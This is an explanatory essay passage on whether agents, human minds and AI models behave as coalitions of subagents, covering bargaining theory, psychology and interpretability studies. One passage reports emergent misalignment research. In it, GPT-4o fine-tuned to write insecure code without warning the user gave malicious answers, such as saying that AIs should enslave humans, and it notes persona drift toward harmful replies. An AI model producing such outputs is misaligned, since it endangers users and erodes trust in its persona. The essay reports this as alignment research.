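The members of Harsanyi's group share one set of probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) works out what happens when the principals, the people an agent acts for, have different beliefs. In its example, Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Half the cake is worth 20 to either of them, and the whole cake is worth 30. If they split it, each gets 20. But both would rather have their robot give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, because each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

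No fixed weights produce this policy. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always cuts the cake, and if it is outside that range, the same person gets the whole cake whatever its color. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal agent must instead multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal gave to what the agent has since observed. With two principals, it chooses the action that maximizes

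w(Alice) × P(Alice's forecast of the evidence) × E(Alice's utility) + w(Bob) × P(Bob's forecast of the evidence) × E(Bob's utility)

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice puts the chance of rain at 80% while Bob puts it at 20%. If it rains, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. If they repeat their forecasts the next day, more rain would move the weights to about 0.94 and 0.06, while a dry day would make them equal again. The agent still uses Bob's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves him, however inaccurate his forecasts have been. If Alice and Bob always made the same forecasts as each other, their weights would not change, and the rule would reduce to Harsanyi's.

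In effect, the principals bet their influence on their beliefs. Wentworth and Lorell had suggested bets as a remedy if David and John disagreed about the odds, and this result shows what form those bets would take.

The merged agent is still one maximizer in the sense that it acts like a single agent unsure whether Alice's or Bob's beliefs and utility function are correct. This uncertainty can be represented by a hidden coin that lands heads with a probability equal to Alice's starting weight. Alice is right if it landed heads, and Bob is right if it landed tails. An agent that doesn't know how the coin landed will treat the weather as evidence, and rain will raise its probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.8. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it is best for such an agent, for some bias of the coin.

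But this coin is a fiction, one that Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, says ties facts to values. He suggests that a person who mixes several outlooks in this way might feel that they were discovering moral truths by observing the world. Someone trying to infer one fixed ranking of cakes and cities from the agent's behavior would find that the ranking changed with the weather.

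The result also doesn't determine what the starting weights should be, and a policy that serves only Alice is Pareto-optimal too. It assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree, although in practice Alice might suspect that Bob knows something she doesn't. It also gives them no reason to be honest, so Alice might exaggerate how well she could do without a deal to get a larger weight. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind and studied how it behaved in a simple environment, but the problem of honesty arises in the negotiation before any such agent exists.

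### Ngo's coalitional agency

*Coalitional agency* (Ngo, 2024) models agents as coalitions, starting from that problem and from the fact that agents learn. Suppose a medieval believer's highest goal is to reach heaven. If the believer later concludes that there is no heaven, they have to drop the goal or turn it into something else, and a fixed utility function doesn't specify which. Ngo treats goals as subagents that look after their own interests and bargain with a further goal of making the whole set more systematic. An agent devoted to one simple goal is then the special case in which this systematizing goal has all the bargaining power. Ngo admits that it is unclear what would make agreements inside a mind binding, but hopes that an agent might keep its past promises so that it can trust its future self to do the same.

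In 2025 Ngo asked what a group of expected-utility maximizers would build if they formed a coalition. They could agree on a complete policy, but then they would have to decide in advance what to do in every possible situation. They could instead build an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, but then each could gain by lying about its own. Ngo therefore expects them to bargain over procedures that reward honesty and also work in situations nobody foresaw. One such procedure is for one person to cut a cake and the other to choose a piece.

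Ngo proposes that an agent form its beliefs through an internal prediction market. Subagents buy shares in claims they think are underpriced and sell shares in claims they think are overpriced, so good forecasters grow richer and more influential, much as they do under Critch and Russell's rule. A prediction market works less well for choosing actions, because a subagent can profit from predicting a single step of a plan but needs control over all the steps to carry it out. Ngo would have subagents bid for that control at auction. The winner pays its bid and receives whatever reward the plan earns, so a subagent that bids more than its plan earns loses money, although subagents may still gain by bidding less than their plans are worth.

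Values can't be traded on a prediction market because no later event reveals which values were right. For values, Ngo favors random-ballot voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Suppose each partner in Grace's couple in the driveway rates their own favorite trip at 10, the other's at 0 and a trip to a lake at 7. Each gets 5 on average if they vote for their own favorites, the mountain and the sea, but 7 if they agree to vote for the lake. Ngo concedes that such bargaining also rewards people for opening with extreme demands.

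Ngo conjectures that maximizers who bargained over procedures would often end up with something like this design. The resulting agent's beliefs would be its market prices and its goals would be the results of its votes, even if no single subagent held those beliefs or goals. Critch and Russell's result is some evidence for the market, since it shows that good forecasters gain influence. Nobody has proved the rest, and Ngo describes the work as vague and tentative.

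### Agents made of agents

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that a group can be an agent in its own right. Suppose a board of three votes on whether the company can afford a factory, whether it needs one, and whether to build it. One member says yes to everything, one thinks the company can afford a factory but doesn't need it, and one thinks the company needs a factory but can't afford it. Two of the three think the company can afford the factory, and two think it needs one, yet two vote against building it. To be consistent, the board has to adopt some view that most of its members reject.

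In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit asks for a mathematical theory of such nested agents, in which wholes and parts are the same kind of object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract doesn't meet this requirement, because a contract can't be a member of something larger. Kulveit also wants the theory to describe conflicts between levels, as when a company tries to make its employees more loyal or gains power at their expense. Kulveit compares the project to the development of game theory, which used the same mathematics to describe strategy in war and cards, subjects that generals and gamblers already knew a great deal about. Most ambitiously, Kulveit hopes the theory could express what it would mean for a whole to be kind to its parts.

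In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) meet Kulveit's basic requirement in a simple setting. They represent both the whole agent and its parts as probability distributions over outcomes. Each distribution describes both what the agent expects and what it favors, and an outcome's utility is the logarithm of its probability. This follows active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which a goal is a belief held so firmly that the agent acts to make it true.

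There are two main ways to merge such agents. One is to average their probabilities, which amounts to letting a randomly chosen member decide. The other is to multiply the probabilities, each raised to the power of that member's weight, and rescale the products to add up to 1. Multiplying gives each member something close to a veto, because an outcome that one member considers almost impossible will be unlikely in the product too. A member benefits from merging if its expected utility is higher under the merged distribution than under its own.

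Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can't make one member better off without making another worse off. The same is true of multiplying when there are only two possible outcomes, because the merged probability falls between the members' own, and the more decided member loses. With three or more outcomes, multiplying can make everyone better off. In the example below, Alice and Bob both like the lake best, and each has a second choice that the other strongly dislikes.

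| Who decides | Mountain | Sea | Lake | Alice's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | 29.9% | 0.1% | 70% | −0.62 |
| Bob alone | 0.1% | 29.9% | 70% | −2.32 |
| Both, by averaging | 15% | 15% | 70% | −1.47 |
| Both, by multiplying | 2.35% | 2.35% | 95.3% | −0.53 |

Bob's position mirrors Alice's, so multiplying benefits both. They gain because the merged agent is more likely to go to the lake than either would be alone. The formula for the gain implies that members can benefit only if the merged distribution is more concentrated than their own. This benefit is odd because Alice could do even better by always going to the lake, but the model ties her behavior to her distribution.

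For some groups of agents, no choice of weights lets every agent gain from a merger. Even when an agent does gain, one of its own parts may end up worse off. The model also implies that if training strengthens one of a language model's personas (the characters it can produce) while barely changing its overall behavior, then similar personas must lose weight or opposed ones must gain it.

Lee and colleagues also prove that any agent can be split into any number of distinct subagents. This makes it trivial to say that an agent can be represented as a coalition, just as Shah showed it is trivial to say that an agent can be represented with a utility function. The existence of a decomposition is therefore no evidence that a trained network contains those parts, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that it is.

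### Wyeth's objections

Cole Wyeth, an AI researcher who works on mathematical models of ideal agents, objected to Ngo that useful agents needn't have subagents. For example, a basic chess engine searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a fixed formula. Ngo agrees that simple agents can be like this, and that repeatedly dividing a complex agent eventually yields simple maximizers, such as one that spends a second picking up a cup. But a chess engine can ignore rules of thumb because it can calculate so far ahead. An agent in the wider world has to form new concepts, and its parts may not share them. When one part proposes a convoluted plan, another should be able to warn that such plans usually fail, even if it can't find the flaw.

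That is a good reason to keep several models of the world. Wyeth agrees, but sees no reason for the models to have their own goals or compete with each other.

Wyeth also thinks that a coalition that works well enough stops being a coalition in any way that matters. A Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms that specialize in floating, stinging, digesting or reproducing, yet people mistake it for a jellyfish because it behaves like a single animal. Wyeth expects the subagents of any highly optimized agent to become parts of one machine in the same way. Ngo didn't address the biological examples. The man o' war may be weaker evidence than it seems, because its organisms all grow from a single fertilized egg and their interests rarely conflict, which isn't true of Alice and Bob.

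Finally, Wyeth suspects that bargains between subagents are unstable, because the members could pick a leader at random and obey it, which would make the merged agent an ordinary maximizer. Ngo answered that a random leader is far from Pareto-optimal. Whether that is true depends on whether Alice and Bob can cut the cake. If they can't, a random leader is the solution under Nash's rule. If they can, and each values half at 20 and the whole at 30, a random leader gives each of them 15 on average, when they could have had 20. But a maximizer that gave their utilities equal weight would also cut the cake, so Ngo's answer is a reason to reject random leaders but doesn't show that the merged agent has to remain a coalition. Ngo's argument that the members can't foresee every choice or check each other's reports is stronger.

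Ngo accepts that coalitions and ideal maximizers would behave alike if they could plan perfectly, but he thinks perfect planning would require far more than superintelligence. Wyeth has since begun to doubt that reasoning by probabilities is a complete theory of intelligence, though he is still not convinced that coalitions are the way forward. Ngo says the theory needs much more mathematics, starting with which structures subagents would settle on through bargaining, and under what conditions.

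## Do human minds and AI systems look like coalitions?

Lee, Kondor and Ngo proved that any agent can, in theory, be split into subagents, so only evidence about how a particular mind works can show whether it actually contains them. Psychologists looked for such evidence in people long before anyone could look for it in a neural network.

### Minds at odds with themselves

In *Sequence introduction*, which opens the essay series *Multiagent Models of Mind*, Kaj Sotala (2019) argues that modeling people as single agents with beliefs and goals often works, but fails to predict some of what they do. For example, people sometimes act against their own better judgment (akrasia), whereas a utility maximizer that knows its best option should take it.

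Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, described a related puzzle in the 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, which treats a mind as a collection of simple processes. Minsky was bored and sleepy while working on a problem, and kept going by imagining that a rival was about to solve it, although the rival had no interest in such problems. In Minsky's account, the part of the mind that wanted to work used anger to hold off sleep. It needed this trick because evolution has removed direct control over sleep and hunger, since a person who could switch them off would not live long. The story rests on introspection, and its evolutionary explanation is a conjecture.

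In a 1974 experiment on self-control by the psychiatrist George Ainslie, pigeons could peck a lit key to get a little food at once, or hold back and get more food later. Most of them almost always pecked. Ainslie then added another key that the pigeons could peck earlier to stop the first key from lighting. Three of the ten pigeons consistently used it to keep themselves from choosing the smaller reward later.

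Ainslie's explanation was that animals and people discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, so that value falls steeply over short delays and then levels off. *akrasia as a collective action problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Maud, who sets her alarm for 6 a.m. and then repeatedly hits snooze. Suppose a lie-in gives Maud an immediate reward worth 60, while getting up gives her a reward worth 100 half a day later. She divides each value by one plus the number of half-days of delay. At bedtime, half a day before the alarm, the lie-in is worth 60/2 = 30 and getting up is worth 100/3 = 33, so she sets the alarm. In the morning the lie-in is worth 60 and getting up only 100/2 = 50, so she stays in bed. If each half-day of delay reduced a reward's value by the same fraction, her preference would never switch.

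Ainslie describes willpower as a bargain among these successive selves. If Maud takes today's choice as a sign of what she will do on the next three mornings, she is in effect choosing for all four. Four lie-ins are then worth 101 and getting up four times is worth 104, so she gets up. The bargain lasts only while she trusts her later selves to keep it. In experiments, choosing for a whole series at once made students and rats more patient, which supports part of Ainslie's account. The claim that people become more patient by bargaining with themselves is an interpretation. The selves Ainslie describes also follow one another in time, so Maud could have a single utility function at any given moment.

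### Voting on what to think about

Sotala's parts exist side by side, and the essays take their mechanism from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain has a workspace that holds very little at once, and a person is conscious of whatever is in it. Many separate systems read its contents and compete to replace them. If a door slams while someone is reading, a system that monitors sounds replaces the book in the workspace with the noise.

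Sotala's *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (2019) describes an imaginary robot designed on this principle. Its subagents vote on what enters the workspace next, and each candidate's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, as in the random ballots that Ngo favors. An intention must stay in the workspace for several moments before the robot acts on it. Suppose the robot once burned itself on a stove. One subagent now raises an alarm at anything that resembles the accident, and a second, called a manager, tries to prevent such situations from arising. When the planning subagent proposes cooking breakfast, the manager votes for anything else until the intention drops out of the workspace. The subagents can't see each other, so the one that narrates the robot's life concludes that the robot is forgetful.

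The manager's name comes from Internal Family Systems, a therapy that Richard Schwartz developed in the 1980s. In this therapy, managers protect a person from "exiles", parts that hold painful memories, while "firefighters" distract the person once an exile has surfaced. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (Sotala, 2019) gives the example of Eric, who learned as a child that refusing a request was unsafe. In adulthood, one part makes him agree to too much, so a second keeps him away from people who might ask him for things. When that isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse.

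On this account, people fail to change when some parts of the mind expect the change to help but others aren't convinced. Sotala adds that the brain gives more weight to parts whose concerns matter more, so settling the disagreement amounts to a rough expected-utility calculation. If that is right, a mind that works internally as a coalition could still behave much like a utility maximizer.

The best evidence for this picture concerns competition between brain systems. Stressed rats keep performing a trained action after its reward has lost its value, which suggests a habit system can take control from a system that plans. Neuroscientists think the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, resolve this competition by strengthening the signals for one action and suppressing those for the others. Experiments also support parts of the workspace theory. A word flashed too briefly for people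 to notice activates some of the brain areas used in reading, while a word they do notice sets off activity across much of the brain. But in a large test published in *Nature* in 2025, the Cogitate Consortium mostly failed to find the second burst of activity that the theory predicts when an image disappears.

None of these experiments shows that a brain contains anything like an exile. The evidence for exiles is mostly what patients and therapists report, and Sotala acknowledged in 2019 that few peer-reviewed studies supported the therapy. There are more now, but they are small. *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention* (Ally, Tobiasz-Veltz and colleagues, 2025) had ten participants and no comparison group. *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems* (Ally, Tobiasz Veltz and colleagues, 2026) enrolled 30 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder,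 of whom 24 completed the study. The patients reported milder symptoms and more self-compassion afterward, but this study also had no comparison group. Even a large trial with good results wouldn't show that the parts exist, since treating a painful memory with kindness might help however the therapist describes it.

Sotala (2022), in *My current take on Internal Family Systems “parts”*, describes parts as clusters of beliefs, emotions and values that become active at different times, not as full minds. Suppose a therapist finds a part that confuses a patient whenever an unpleasant thought comes up. Sotala guesses that the patient once happened to get confused while uncomfortable, felt relief, and learned to repeat whatever had caused the confusion. One could call this a learned reaction without mentioning subagents, but describing it as having an aim adds a prediction. If the pattern exists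 to relieve discomfort, it should fade once the patient finds a better way to get relief, whereas a mere reflex might not.

### Shards

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two alignment researchers, proposed a similar account of both people and AI in 2022. In their shard theory, a shard is a set of computations that similar past rewards have strengthened and that particular situations activate. When a baby first tastes juice, its brain strengthens the thoughts and movements that led to the taste, so the baby reaches for juice the next time it sees some. As the baby learns to predict what its actions will do, this juice shard begins to favor plans that lead to juice, such as crawling to the kitchen, and competes with shards for company or warmth.

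In this theory, reward shapes an agent, but the agent does not necessarily come to want reward. A system trained by reinforcement would develop many partial values, each tied to the situations in which it formed. Turner and Pope hoped that an AI with many values might keep some that people share, even if its training was imperfect.

In 2023, Turner and several collaborators looked for shards in a small network that controlled a mouse in a maze. Other researchers had trained the network on mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. It was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close to the point where the two paths split. Turner's group found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese, and by changing the activity in these channels they could often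 send the mouse to a place they chose. They also recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference while the mouse was moving. The mouse then behaved roughly as if there were no cheese, but it still headed for the corner.

A single utility function that gave value to both cheese and the corner could fit the mouse's original behavior. The intervention is better evidence for separate parts, because it removed one pull and left the other. But nobody found evidence of bargaining between the two pulls, and one small network is weak evidence of how a large one would develop. Later in 2023, Turner and others used the same kind of subtraction to steer language models, for instance toward kinder replies. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found something closer to a unified planner in a network trained by reward to push boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban.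 It formed plans several moves ahead, and changing its internal representation of a plan changed what it did. Training by reward can therefore produce long-range planning as well as reactions to nearby cheese, although a puzzle with only one goal gives a network little opportunity to develop several.

### One model, many characters

Language models get most of their training from predicting text, which doesn't reward any particular outcome in the world. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that they are therefore poorly described as single maximizers. A model that predicts text well has to predict what all kinds of people and fictional characters would say. Janus compares the model to the laws of physics and the characters to things that exist under those laws. A model can write lines for a villain who wants to rule the world without having that goal itself.

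Murray Shanahan and colleagues made a similar case in *Nature* in 2023. If someone asks a model to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, then regenerates its final answer several times, the model may name a different object each time. Each object fits the model's earlier answers, but the object varies because none was fixed at the start.

A model with many personas isn't necessarily a coalition. The members of a coalition decide together what the whole does, whereas a model usually produces one persona at a time, like an actor who can play different roles. The personas would be more like subagents if several of them influenced the same decision.

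Developers give most models further training so that they speak as one persona, a helpful assistant. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine how firmly that persona holds. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to a set of unrelated questions about a fifth of the time, saying for example that AIs should enslave humans. Researchers at OpenAI traced such changes partly to an internal feature associated with villainous characters, and reversed them with a small amount of ordinary training. In *Persona vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery, and used them to predict how new training data would change its character.

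Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of three open models as they played hundreds of characters. The main difference among the characters was how much they resembled the usual assistant. Models stayed close to the assistant during coding work but drifted away when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model to reflect on its own nature. Holding the activity within its normal range reduced harmful replies. The assistant persona is stable enough to measure and reinforce, but both training and conversation can move a model away from it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that later training mainly selects and refines one of the characters a model has already learned. They leave open whether anything in the model besides the persona has aims.

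### Do a model's choices add up?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model's choices fit a single utility function. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which outcome in a pair they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and each pair appeared in both orders. The researchers then gave each outcome an average utility and an amount of random variation, and checked how well these numbers predicted choices they had held back.

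The predictions improved as models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, and the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Simple statistical tools could also recover the utilities from a model's internal activity. This shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the model uses it to choose. The maze researchers tested for that kind of use in their model by changing its activity.

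A utility function can fit an agent's choices well and still miss some of its conflicts. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices implied valuing lives in some countries far above lives in others, which the model may deny if asked directly. They also found that it discounts delayed money hyperbolically, as Maud discounts a day's work. An agent that discounts this way can have a utility function today that conflicts with the one it will have tomorrow. However, GPT-4o may have picked up this pattern from human writing, and it didn't actually have to wait for the money.

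The researchers took larger models' more decisive answers as a sign that their preferences are complete. But a model with a preferential gap still has to answer "A" or "B", so its answer can't reveal the gap. A better test is to improve one option slightly, as with the olives on Wentworth's pizza, and see whether the model's answers change.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran a test of this kind. They took 100 of the same outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. They asked each model to choose between every version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, ten times with the options in each order. For each outcome and alternative, a curve shows how often the model chose each version. A curve passes if it never falls as the versions improve. The table gives the share of curves that passed for the models tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

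| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 in both conditions, so these results don't support the idea that coherence simply grows with size. Reasoning helped all three GPT models a great deal, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it. Almost all the models ranked the versions correctly at least 94% of the time when comparing them directly, so the failures don't come from confusion about which version is better.

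A failure means different things for different kinds of agent. Suppose a model prefers an excellent generator to a good one and compares each with a new park. If it applies one utility function without error, its curve can't fall, but it may be flat at 0% if the park is much better than any generator, or at 100% if the park is much worse. If the model has a preferential gap between generators and parks, the curve depends on how it picks when it has to answer. Picking at random gives a flat curve near 50%, while picking based on an irrelevant detail of the wording could make the curve rise or fall.

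A coalition with fixed members and a simple vote wouldn't produce a falling curve either, if every member prefers the excellent generator to the good one. Any member who votes for the good generator over the park will also vote for the excellent one. A falling curve is therefore as much evidence against this kind of coalition as against a single utility function. A coalition could produce a falling curve if the wording changed which members had influence, as shard theory would suggest.

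Noise could also produce many of the dips. On average, the best-fitting curve that moves in only one direction explained 93% of the variation, so most reversals were probably small. Ajayi and colleagues reply that the models usually chose decisively, but they used a setting that removes most randomness from a model's answers, so a quirk of wording could decide all ten repetitions. They also reply that failures were concentrated in certain subjects, but the subjects with the most failures, religion and personal freedom, had only one and three sets of versions.

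Flat curves cause the opposite problem, because they pass the test. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score but the flattest curves. With reasoning on, its choices showed a reliable trend in only 58% of cases, the lowest share of any model. It may have strong priorities that small improvements don't affect, or gaps in its preferences that the format hides. Letting models answer "neither" and then improving each option in turn would help distinguish these explanations.

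### Voices in a chain of thought

The reasoning that helped the GPT models sometimes reads like a conversation. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) collected reasoning on 8,262 problems from two models trained to reason, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from four ordinary models, and had another AI model judge each text. After adjusting for length and problem, they found that DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to pose and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective. The judge also divided the texts into voices with different personalities and expertise. On transcripts of human debates with the names removed, it assigned 82% of words to the right speaker with two speakers and 69% with four.

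The researchers tested whether the conversational style matters by amplifying an internal feature linked to expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", in a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. On 1,024 puzzles about combining numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Suppressing the feature lowered it to 23.8%. Amplifying it also made the model check its work and backtrack more, so part of the gain may come from those behaviors. In another experiment, a small model rewarded only for correct answers and proper formatting began to question and contradict itself more during training. Small models trained first on dialogues also learned faster than those trained first on monologues.

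These results support the claim that an exchange of perspectives helps a model reason, but the voices need not be subagents. Kim and colleagues classified them by personality and expertise, and took no position on whether they are a simulated group or one mind imagining a group. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a sentence, one voice proposed vivid wording and another objected that it added an idea missing from the original, but both were trying to produce a good rewrite. This fits Wyeth's view that an agent can benefit from several models of the world without each having its own goals. A voice would look more like a subagent if it kept pressing for the same outcome across different problems, even when that led to a wrong answer, but the study didn't test for this.
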